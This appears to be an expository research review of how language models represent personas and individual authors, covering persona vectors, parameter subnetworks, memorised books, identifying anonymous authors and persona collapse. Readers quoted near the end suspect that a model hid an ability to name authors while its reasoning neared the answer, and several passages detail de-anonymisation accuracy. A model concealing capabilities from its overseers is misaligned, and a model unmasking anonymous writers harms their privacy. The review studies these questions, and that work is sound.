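Steering along a single direction, the Assistant Axis, influenced whether models took on a whole human identity across many roles. Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles, including economist and debugger, that models usually adopt while still describing themselves as AI. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When it was steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

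Post-training might have created this arrangement, so Lu and colleagues also examined base models. They had the base version of Gemma read the role-playing answers that the post-trained version had written, and found nearly identical components. The base model therefore distinguishes between finished answers along the same lines, though this doesn't show that it would use those lines when writing its own characters. In a second test, they added the Assistant Axis from post-trained models to two base models and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations described more therapists and consultants and fewer religious callings, so the direction was already associated with helpful people before post-training.

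Beckmann and Butlin infer from a small experiment on Qwen that the model may use the same axis to represent its own persona and the user's. They used a conversation that gradually leads the model to claim consciousness, and kept its activations near the Assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies. This had almost no effect on where its activations fell along the axis while it read the user's messages. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from one conversation with one model.

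Two other studies found few dimensions in different material. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, extracted vectors for eight personas in each of four models. The personas were styles of reasoning, such as a planner, a solver and a verifier. To estimate how many independent directions the eight vectors really used, they calculated the effective rank. If the directions carry shares p₁ to p₈ of the variance, the usual formula is

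effective rank = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²)

The effective rank is 8 if eight directions contribute equally and 1 if a single direction carries everything. The four models had effective ranks between 1.85 and 3.74, which suggests that the vectors share directions. But a solver and a verifier do similar work, so some overlap between their vectors is unsurprising. The vectors may also be less specific than their labels imply. When Herrmann and colleagues used the vectors to predict whether a model's answer was correct, the predictions were not clearly better than those from random directions.

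Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied models' outputs instead of their activations. They built a table with a row for each opening passage and columns for possible continuations, using numbers based on the log probabilities that a model gave to the next tokens. A table has low rank if every row is a mix of a few basic rows. The tables were close to low rank for a wide range of models, and the pattern emerged early in pre-training. The researchers could also approximate a model's response to one prompt by mixing its outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. This fits the idea that a model makes varied texts from common ingredients. But the result concerns text in general, so those ingredients may reflect the language that authors share rather than similarities between their personalities.

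### What a few components leave out

Separately stored records can also have few dimensions. A gazetteer might list the latitude and longitude of a million villages. Two numbers are enough to give each village's position, but the book still has a million entries, and nobody could work out where one village is from the others. Similarly, a model could store a separate record for each author and still place all the authors in a space with 19 dimensions. Having few dimensions shows that personas resemble one another in an orderly way, which is consistent with both accounts.

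Variance is also a poor guide to what identifies an individual. In a set of passport photographs, lighting may account for most of the variance, while small differences around the eyes distinguish one person from another. The components that account for 70% of the variance between roles leave out the other 30%, which could include much of what separates one librarian from another.

Effective rank has the same limitation. If one direction carries 70% of the variance and seven others share the remaining 30% equally, the effective rank is about 2, although all eight directions carry information. Golowich and colleagues' tables have no sharp cut-off either. For one OLMo model, the size of the kth component fell roughly as k^−0.54. If a table had 10,000 components that followed this rule exactly, the first 100 would account for about 62% of the variance and the other 9,900 for 38%.

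The role components explain even less of the variance in ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues measured activations during 18,777 Assistant replies from a public collection of chats, and the components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies. But an author's persona includes what the author knows, and knowledge appears in a text as content. The unexplained variance could therefore contain most of what a detailed record of an author would hold.

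Averaging removes specific facts even more thoroughly. If a model playing Ines Valcourt, the imaginary piano tuner, mentioned the tuning fork in Ghent in one of 1,200 answers, that answer would have a weight of less than 0.1% in her role vector. Her vector would probably be close to those of other grumpy craftspeople, whether or not the model had stored anything about her.

The choice of roles also limits what the analysis can find. Lu and colleagues' list contains types such as teenager and consultant, but no two individuals of the same type. An analysis of these roles can find the directions that separate a teenager from a consultant, but not the ones that separate one consultant from another. An analysis of 463 vectors also can't find more than 462 components, however many the model uses. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, since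 it comes from one study of fairly small models.

They also propose that this space contains a few stable regions that a model tends to fall into and has trouble leaving. The Assistant is the best-supported example, and an evil persona that appears in emergent misalignment is another. In their view, a model can imitate Charles Darwin without a region for him, because the imitation is a shallow role on top of a deeper persona. They cite a 2026 study by Sturgeon and colleagues, in which a model's representation of what is true stayed largely intact while it convincingly played historical figures. But their definition of a persona covers only stable profiles that recur across contexts. If there are only a few such regions, the model must store what it knows about Darwin's work on barnacles elsewhere.

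*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) shows directly that averaged vectors miss something. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each as 22 different characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then took on each character again, read the summaries and judged whether it had written them. No character claimed another's summaries as readily as the character who had written them, so the model could tell the characters apart to some extent even from single sentences.

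When the ordinary Assistant was the judge, it claimed a character's summaries less often the further that character's vector was from its own, with a correlation of −0.88. When another character was the judge, the correlation averaged only −0.26. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. Distance cannot explain this difference because it is the same in both directions. G. suggests that an unusual character compares the text with what the Assistant would have written, which would make the Assistant a common reference point for the other characters.

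### Looking for separate parameters

Activations can show that personas share directions, but testing whether each persona has its own machinery requires examining the model's parameters. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) claim that each persona does have its own machinery. They looked for subnetworks, the parts of a model that remain after some of its parameters are set to zero.

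They first ran a model on a small set of texts that expressed a persona and recorded the average size of each activation. They then scored each parameter:

score = size of the parameter × average size of the activation it multiplies

A parameter with a high score has a large effect on how the model processes that persona's text. In a typical test, Ye and colleagues kept the top-scoring 40% of the parameters feeding into each unit and removed the rest, without further training. Each persona has its own list of parameters to keep, called a mask.

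The masks worked fairly well. In tests of Myers–Briggs personality types, the best setting gave the model the intended type 75% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about how characters from *Friends* would respond, one model's accuracy was 42% with a mask, compared with 18% with a prompt. The method also worked on a base model, so it does not depend on post-training.

The masks for opposite personality types kept almost the same parameters, so they aren't good evidence for separate storage. The masks for introverts and extraverts differed by an average of 1.34%, and those for the two ends of the other three scales differed by even less. The pruned models also kept most of their general abilities, and their score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 37.8% to 36.2%. So an "introvert subnetwork" is mostly an ordinary language model, with a small difference that makes it more introverted.

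Other masks overlapped much less. The masks for power-seeking and wealth-seeking personas shared 40% of the parameters that at least one of them kept. With another pruning method, they shared only 24%. Two random masks that each kept 40% of the parameters would share 25%. These numbers are hard to reconcile with a difference of about 1% between opposite personalities. The personas and settings differed, but the gap between 40% and 24% suggests that the overlap also depends heavily on the pruning method.

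Ye and colleagues also built non-overlapping masks for opposing personas. The procedure forces this separation by excluding the parameters chosen for the power-seeking persona from the mask for the power-rejecting one. These masks work, which shows that a model can express a trait with only some of its parameters, but doesn't show that training stored the trait there.

A mask can also bring in information from outside the model. It marks each parameter to be kept or removed, so a mask for a model with 13 billion parameters can hold billions of bits, far more than any author's record would need. The researchers built the masks from examples of the persona, and accuracy on characters from *Sherlock* rose from 40% with five examples to 51% with 100. The additional examples may have helped to locate a persona already in the model, but they may also have supplied some of it.

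Another of their experiments supports the idea that personas share parts. They gave a model the mask for one personality type and then restored the removed parameters in one component at a time. For most of the attention components, which move information between tokens, this changed very little. But restoring one early component changed the model's answers on all four Myers–Briggs scales. On the two scales where the model's original type differed from the new one, the answers moved back towards the original. On one of these, the answers had favoured the new type by 15 to 4 and now favoured the original by 13 to 6. On the other two scales, a preference that both types share became weaker. We would expect this if the traits share parameters, although a single component has millions of parameters and could hold separate ones for each trait.

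The model could not reliably switch between the closely related types INFP and INFJ, whose activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99 near the top of the network. This also suggests that the types share parts, because if each were stored independently, closely related types should be no harder to separate than distant ones.

### Whether traits add up

If the generalisation account is right, it should be possible to combine traits as well as find them individually. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) derives conditions under which adding persona vectors would work. The main condition follows from a simplified case.

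Suppose that two persona vectors have length one, and that moving along a vector by one unit raises the score for its trait by one. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the vectors. If we add the whole of vector A and λ times vector B, the scores change by

trait A: 1 + λα
trait B: λ + α

If the vectors are perpendicular (α = 0), setting λ to 1 produces both traits in full. If they are similar (α = 0.5), setting λ to 0.5 is enough to produce trait B in full, because vector A already supplies the other half. If they partly oppose each other (α = −0.5), setting λ to 1 produces only half of each trait, and increasing λ to strengthen trait B weakens trait A further.

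A negative λ removes trait B. This leaves trait A unchanged if the two vectors are perpendicular, but removes some of trait A if they are similar. For example, if the directions for rudeness and sarcasm nearly coincide, it would be difficult to make a character less rude without making it less sarcastic.

Ma and colleagues prove more careful versions of these rules and extend them to a new persona. They use the Big Five, psychology's standard personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. If the direction for a new persona lies almost entirely within the space spanned by the vectors for these five traits, a suitable mixture of those vectors produces it. The model would then need no separate record of that persona's personality.

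These theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. The proofs assume that trait scores rise almost in a straight line for small movements, with an error that can grow with the square of the distance. Adding thirty perpendicular vectors of equal length makes that squared distance thirty times as large as adding one, so a detailed persona could easily leave the region where the rules apply. The result about new personas also assumes that the Big Five directions are perpendicular, although Ma and colleagues acknowledge that real trait directions can be correlated. Their experiments tested only whether a way of scoring traits gave stable results when they reworded the prompts, not the rules for adding or removing traits.

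Ye and colleagues did try a combination, mixing 70% of a mask for introversion with 30% of a mask for thinking (as opposed to feeling, on the Myers–Briggs scale). The model's introverted answers rose from 5 to 8 out of 14, and its thinking answers rose from 8 to 10 out of 20. Answers on the other two scales changed little or not at all. Both increases are in the right direction, but they are small and come from a single mixture. Introverted thinkers are also common among real authors, so even a perfect result would not show that a model can produce a combination it never saw in training.

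### Room in activations and room in parameters

A lack of room in the activations probably doesn't explain why models use few directions. A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions that are all exactly perpendicular, but it can hold vastly more if they only need to be nearly perpendicular.

Suppose we choose N directions at random and want the cosine between any two of them to be no larger than ε in size. The probability that a particular pair breaks this limit is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number that break it is less than N²e^(−dε²/2). This is no more than one if

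N = e^(dε²/4)

so at least one set of that many directions must satisfy the limit. With 8,192 dimensions, a common width for a large model, and ε = 0.1, N is about 780 million, and every pair of directions is within six degrees of perpendicular.

A model also doesn't need a separate direction for each persona. If it could distinguish just three levels on each of Llama's 19 role components, it could represent 3¹⁹ combinations, which is more than a billion. Activations therefore have enough capacity to represent any one of a billion personas.

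But activations represent only the text that the model is currently processing. Beckmann and Butlin showed that activations can easily change while the parameters stay the same. As a model writes, it uses information saved from its activations on earlier tokens. In a conversation where Qwen had come to claim consciousness, they shifted the information saved from the model's own earlier replies about 15% towards the Assistant, without changing the text. Before the shift, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. Afterwards, it called itself a language model all ten times. The parameters, and so whatever they stored about any author, were the same in both cases.

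A model's parameters have to hold everything it knows about all its authors at once, including those unrelated to the current text. Storing a direction for each of a billion authors as a separate row of 8,192 parameters would take 8.2 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Kimi K3 has, even though the directions would fit comfortably in its activations if those were also 8,192 wide. Directions for 240 shared traits would take about 2 million parameters. Authors can share these directions because the model can work out each author's position along them from the text it is reading.

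The same model could also store detailed records of some authors and use its activations only to point to those records. Persona vectors for pirates and librarians can't show whether such a record exists for a particular writer. To find out, researchers have to give the model the writer's name and look for details it could not have inferred.

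## Which authors models know individually

Most of a model's ability to predict text comes from inferring traits that authors share, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect it to store something about individual authors. Feldman (2019) proposed it in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* to explain why the best image classifiers fit almost every example in their training data, including odd and mislabelled ones, although they will probably never be given those exact pictures again.

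### Why a good predictor memorises rare cases

Feldman treats each category as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, vary by species, angle and background. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some of the rare ones appear exactly once in a training set.

Memorising a one-off example can help a learner if the example's subpopulation accounts for about one case in n, because another member may well turn up later and the learner will probably classify it correctly. If the subpopulation is much rarer, memorising gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell how rare its subpopulation is, so the learner has to memorise both kinds of example to get the benefit.

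Feldman's main theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. Feldman considers 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and 50,000 training examples. Each one-off example that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/50,000 to its error rate. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, so a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points higher than the best possible learner's.

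Feldman measures how far a learner has memorised an example by taking the probability of the right answer after training with that example and subtracting the probability after training without it. Suppose a model trained on the posts of Ines Valcourt, the imaginary piano tuner, gives Ghent as the location of her lost tuning fork with a probability of 0.6, and the same model trained without them does so with a probability of 0.001. The difference is 0.599, so the first model has memorised this detail. Her use of "whilst" would score close to zero, because the model would have learned it from other writers anyway. So the theory gives a reason to store what is peculiar to an author, but no reason to store the rest of her persona separately.

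The theorem is about classification, and how well it applies to authors depends on two conditions. First, memorising one example must improve predictions for others in the same subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. An author's unsigned posts often lack the link this requires. Second, the model must have enough capacity to memorise. Feldman argues that limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model, can reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones. If that holds for authors, a language model should keep records of the authors it encounters most and lose the others.

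As evidence, Feldman cites image classifiers whose training method prevents them from memorising individual labels. They recognised photographed house numbers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained without that restriction. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports support from both images and language, but finds it unclear how far the theory's settings apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. If so, individual records and shared traits would support each other.

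### Books that models can recite

The most literal kind of record is text that a model can reproduce word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for such text from 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict threshold, because a model reaches it only if it gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average. In books published after the models were trained, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached it.

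The results varied greatly between books. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.4% of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. The model had memorised almost all of *1984*. For most of the 200 books, though, coverage was under 2% even at the lower threshold. The researchers had deliberately picked half of the sample, including many popular books. In random passages from the full collection of nearly 200,000 books, the rate was about 0.6%.

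A model evidently doesn't always retain a book it was trained on. Llama 1 65B and Pythia 12B had the same *Harry Potter* text in their training data, but coverage at the 1% level was 25% for Llama and 0.4% for Pythia.

Lack of room for one more novel can't explain why *Sandman Slim* is missing. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or roughly 68,000 tokens. At three bits per token, memorising it would take about 200,000 bits. A model with 70 billion parameters could hold some 700,000 books of that length at two bits per parameter, if it stored nothing else. A better explanation is how often a book's text is repeated in the training data. Cooper and colleagues expected popular books to be memorised more because other sources duplicate their text, and in the experiments with invented biographies, storage also depended heavily on the number of exposures.

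A model can recite an author's writing without having a persona for that author. It could complete every sentence Valcourt published and still be unable to predict what she would think of a new electronic tuner. To answer in character, it would have to draw general conclusions about her from her posts and connect them to her name. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce passages from the King James Bible, presumably because they are all over the web. Many people wrote and translated those passages, so the model's memory of them can hardly be a record of one person.

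Llama's failure to recite *Sandman Slim* is weak evidence that it lacks information about Kadrey, since it could have learned about him from interviews and reviews.

Memorised text still has some connection to meaning, however. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that 23 prompts about different parts of *Midnight's Children* could all lead a model to the same passage. They suggest that models associate stored text with plots and authors, so that either can trigger recall. A link from an author to existing sentences is one part of a record of that author, but it isn't enough to predict what that author would write next.

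### Naming the author of an unseen text

A text that is new to the model is a better test, because the model can't recite it from memory. Suppose someone pastes in a new, unsigned post by Valcourt. If the model names her without further help, it must have stored her name along with something that distinguishes her. It could describe the author as a retired British craftsperson, or identify her by comparing the post with samples from ten bloggers in the prompt, without such a record.

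Gwern, in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, uses "truesight" for a model's ability to infer facts about an author from a text, including age, sex, nationality and, for people who have published enough, identity. An impressive case of truesight therefore may or may not involve a stored record of the author. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Claude knows who you are* cites an example from the Claude Opus 4.6 documentation in which the model identified a native Russian speaker from six rather bland English words. It could do this for millions of Russians whose writing was not in its training data.

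Gwern also proposes a way to measure how much truesight improves a model's predictions. Researchers would force the model to assume that author X wrote a text by author Y, then see how much worse its predictions became. His illustrative figure for social media is 0.01 bits per character, or about 0.04 bits per token. He expects age, sex, location and name to account for most of the benefit, and tens of thousands of subtler attributes to account for the rest. The experiment would test the earlier estimates of how few bits a record of an author saves.

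Researchers have long studied authorship by matching texts against supplied samples. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models which of several bloggers had written a post. When the prompt identified the bloggers only by anonymous labels, the best model was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates (33.3% by chance) and 8.0% with 15 (6.7% by chance). These results don't show that the models had no records of the bloggers, because even a perfect record would be useless without knowing which blogger each label referred to. Adding information about each blogger's style consistently improved the results. Habib and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 84% with samples, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5. Such scores measure how well a model compares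 texts, not what it remembers about the people who wrote them.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., November 2026) provides the main evidence on recall. It tested whether models could name the author of a single text without a list of candidates, writing samples or web access. The table gives the results for two Claude models. The first five rows cover texts that were unpublished or that appeared after the model's training data ended.

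| Texts | Model | Correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| 15 stories by authors with over a million ratings on Goodreads | Fable 5.2 | 100% |
| Peer reviews published by *Nature* journals | Fable 5.2 | 78% |
| Comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the past year | Fable 5.2 | 69% |
| 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference | Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Research papers (naming at least one author) | Fable 5.2 | 46% |
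| Stories by authors the model rated as well known to it | Opus 5.5 | 92% |
| Stories by authors the model rated as moderately familiar | Opus 5.5 | 20% |
| 91 stories by unknown authors | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The conference reviews are particularly good evidence because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names ever became public, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from what it had learned about them elsewhere. When Fable 5.2 gave its confidence as 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, whereas a random guess among several thousand people would almost never be right.

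As Feldman's theory would predict, accuracy depends on how familiar the author is to the model. Companies don't publish these models' training data, so Desai and colleagues couldn't measure how much of each author's writing was in it. Instead, they gave a model only the author's name and asked it to rate how familiar the author was. Opus 5.5 named under 2% of the authors it had rated as completely unfamiliar. It also failed to identify any Reddit account that had no earlier activity in the forum being tested.

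Most of those active Reddit users are not famous, but they write a lot. If a post averages 60 tokens, 500 posts in a year come to 30,000 tokens, close to the 33,000 or so that the rich record in the earlier storage budget required. So the model recognises some obscure people, but not those who have left only a handful of comments.

Correctly naming a text's author shows that a model has stored something about that person, but not how much. Subject matter can supply many of the 30 bits needed to pick out one person in a billion. A paper on an unusual problem may point to a single research group, and a review often reveals the reviewer's speciality. To use these clues, the model must have stored who works on what, but it might know little else about the person. Getting from a text to a name also doesn't show that the model can get from the name to the person's habits and opinions, which it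 would need to do to write as them.

Anecdotes suggest that the records include style as well as subject matter. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 125 words from an unpublished political column. The model named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. This may not be very surprising, since she has published many political columns, but Claude also named her as the author of a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay written 15 years earlier. Piper found its explanations for these guesses mostly absurd, so they are a poor guide to what the model used.

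In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) replicated the result with his own writing, although he considers himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. One reader of Piper's article suspected that the model associates her with this guessing game and tries her name first. That is difficult to rule out for one well-known journalist, but it could hardly explain thousands of correctly named conference reviewers.

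In her article, Piper describes testing messages by a friend who had little writing online, with the friend's permission. Claude couldn't name the friend, but it guessed two other members of the same chat channel, both with more of an internet presence. Given other passages, it named other mutual friends. The model had apparently picked up habits of speech that the group shares, then named the members it had records of. We would expect this if a model infers traits for everyone but stores records of only a minority.

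### Imitating ordinary writers

A model that had a blogger's persona should be able to write like her. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3 32B, an open post-trained model, imitate 50 bloggers. For each post, the model received a neutral summary of what to write about. In three of the four conditions, it also received information about the blogger's style, such as five sample posts or a written profile. The model generated 1,000 posts in total.

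Sawant scored the generated posts with LUAR, a network that other researchers had trained on millions of Reddit posts. LUAR turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts by the same person get similar lists. The score is the cosine similarity between the list for five generated posts and the list for five real posts by the target blogger. The ceiling is 0.756, the average score for two sets of real posts by the same blogger, and the floor is 0.626, the score for real posts by two different bloggers.

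All four methods scored below the floor, which, taken literally, means that a post written to imitate a blogger was less like her writing than a random stranger's post. Posts generated without any information about style scored 0.484, and the best method, which used five samples, scored 0.508.

The model may still have learned something from the samples, because its posts varied with the blogger they imitated. Posts imitating the same blogger scored 0.932 against each other, and LUAR separated same-target pairs from different-target pairs with an accuracy of 0.918, where 0.5 is chance. Some of this may be due to subject matter, since the summaries came from each blogger's own posts. Even posts imitating different bloggers scored 0.858 against each other, so all the generated posts share a voice that comes from the model and sets them apart from human writing. When Sawant compared generated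 posts with real ones, the accuracy fell to 0.632.

So a score below the floor could mean that the model missed the blogger's habits, or that it noticed them but its usual style obscured them. The score might also exaggerate the difference a human reader would notice. Sawant argues that LUAR isn't merely detecting machine-written text, because it also distinguishes between the targets, but it could easily be doing both. He leaves tests with human readers to future work.

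Other scoring methods gave different results. When a language model checked posts for each blogger's typical traits, it found 54% of them in posts based on written profiles but only 43% in the bloggers' own posts. *PersonalBench* (2026), which reports these scores, calls this test circular because a language model had picked out the traits for the profiles in much the same way as for the test.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six more capable models, including GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. The models received samples of each person's reviews. Most did badly, and their texts were again distinct from the human ones. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors reuse their own. Reviewers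 with more consistent samples were easier to imitate, but having a distinctive style made no reliable difference.

According to Gupta and Ishihara's summary, *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found that four earlier models imitated everyday authors better in news articles and emails than in forum posts and blogs. Gupta and Ishihara also cite research on more deliberate impersonation methods, which fooled authorship tests up to 78% of the time. Results from a simple prompt may therefore understate what a model can do.

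All three studies supplied samples in the prompt, so they tested what models could infer from those samples, not what the models had stored about each author. For famous writers, a model can also draw on what it learned in training. Gupta and Ishihara cite work in which readers failed to detect imitations of individual authors.

A network can learn one person's style if training concentrates on that person. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) took separate storage to its extreme by training a different GPT-2-type model on the books of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others.

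Liu and colleagues report that Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on individual authors' books and got high-quality new writing in those authors' distinctive styles. Because the fine-tuning supplied the books, the result doesn't show what the models had already stored about the authors. It does show that fine-tuning can replace a post-trained model's usual voice with an imitation of an author's.

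### Personas that come out alike

The people with the least written about them exist only as a description in a prompt. A model can't have a record of them, but if it builds personas from traits, it should still keep them distinct. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, tested this on a simulated social network. They took personas from accounts on Moltbook, a network for AI agents, and gave each one to several different models. Each prompt contained a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts. A classifier using the choice of words in the new posts could identify the persona 33% of the time, about 14 times the rate for guessing, and the underlying model 92% of the time.

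The personas therefore had a clear effect, but a much smaller one than the model did. A fair comparison would account for the number of options, since there were only five models but a few dozen personas. Even so, both figures fit Sawant's picture of a strong common voice with modest variations.

In larger groups, personas vary much less than real people do, which researchers call persona collapse. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. The models answered a standard 44-question personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people.

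The researchers measured coverage, the share of real people who have at least one simulated persona at least as close to them as their closest human neighbours. It ranged from 6% to 80% across the models. They also estimated how many independent ways the answers vary around each point. This was 14.4 for people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the eight models. The eighth model had a value of 22.3 but the lowest coverage, so its personas varied a great deal without resembling real people. Adding more personas hardly helped. When the researchers gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real participants, its answers fell into separate clusters, while the participants' own answers were spread evenly.

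The models also exaggerated traits. Xiao and colleagues compared personas meant to be high in a trait with personas meant to be low in it. In the models that followed their instructions most faithfully, the two groups differed by more than six standard deviations. The researchers contrast this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between ordinary groups of people, but that comparison is a little unfair because ordinary groups aren't selected for the trait. If a trait follows a bell curve, the highest and lowest thirds of people differ by about four standard deviations. The models' personas were still exaggerated, but less than the original comparison suggests.

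Adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily make it more distinct. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that personas moved closer together as their descriptions gained attributes. The paper attributes this to interference between attributes and finds that prompt length alone can't explain it. This counts against the simplest generalisation account, in which a model can keep adding traits until it has described a unique person.

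But a model that gives nearly the same answers for every persona may still have the relevant knowledge. CoSER-Llama-8B, one of Xiao and colleagues' models, chose the middle option for 84% of its answers to the personality questionnaire. On moral questions, the same model with the same personas used a wider range of answers than any other model. The personas differed on those questions, so the model must have kept some ability to tell them apart.

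*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found a similar gap by asking about the same population in two ways. A model either estimated directly what share of people would choose each option, or played many separate characters who each made a choice. The characters converged on a common answer in 85% of cases, and on one question about food, 96% of them chose the same option. With GLM-5.2, about 42% of the characters would have had to change their choice to match the model's direct estimate. That estimate could be wrong about real people, but the model evidently represented more variety than its characters showed.

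### Stored but not expressed

Post-training probably explains part of the gap between what a model stores and what it expresses, because it rewards a single helpful voice. Testing this requires comparing a base model with its post-trained version, and the clearest comparison so far is for memorised books. Liu and colleagues examined both versions of Llama-3.1-405B. The base model could reproduce much of the text of the books they tested, while the post-trained version reproduced almost none. Further training on novels by Haruki Murakami brought most of that text back, which suggests that post-training had not erased it.

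Researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4o. Before further training, it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of 81 books. After further training on Murakami's novels alone, it and two other models could reproduce long passages by more than 30 other authors. Murakami's novels don't contain those passages, so the models must have stored them beforehand. Further training on artificial stories recovered very little text.

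Liu and colleagues report that models reproduced up to 85–90% of certain books, but they count any matching run of five words or more, and about three quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. The longest runs, at over 460 words, are much better evidence of storage.

A newer version of a model can also fail to recognize authors that the previous version recognized. *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Stevens's post, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 refused to guess far more often than Opus 4.7 had, and never correctly named the post's author when it did guess. Another writer reported that Opus 4.7 had named her from a prompt, but that Opus 4.8, given the same prompt, needed four rounds of persuasion and then left her out of its first twenty names. She had earlier seen Opus 4.8 identify her from 500 words of a different text.

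Readers disagreed about the cause. Some thought Anthropic had trained the model to hide an ability it still had, and one had noticed its reasoning come suspiciously close to the right person before it gave up. Others pointed out that Opus 4.8 had also become worse at unrelated tasks, or suggested that a change in the training data might have weakened the records themselves. The later models that Desai and colleagues tested rarely refused, so the change in Opus 4.8 was not the start of a lasting trend.

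Accuracy also depends on how much a given model reasons. Raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit users it rated as only a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% on those it rated as very familiar. Reasoning doesn't change the parameters, so they already held whatever the model needed to name the additional users. A low-effort test would have missed most of the less familiar users the model could name.

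Gwern writes, "Sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence." This limitation matters most for people who have written little. If a model fails to name one of them, it may have no record of that person, or it may have a faint one that the test did not bring out.

One reader of the post about Opus 4.8 suggested comparing a DeepSeek base model with its post-trained version to see which is better at naming authors. The same comparison could help explain persona collapse, since all eight models Xiao and colleagues studied were already post-trained. Post-training would be the likely cause if a base model's characters varied as much as real people do. If they clustered as tightly as the post-trained models' characters, the base model's knowledge of how people differ would be narrow.
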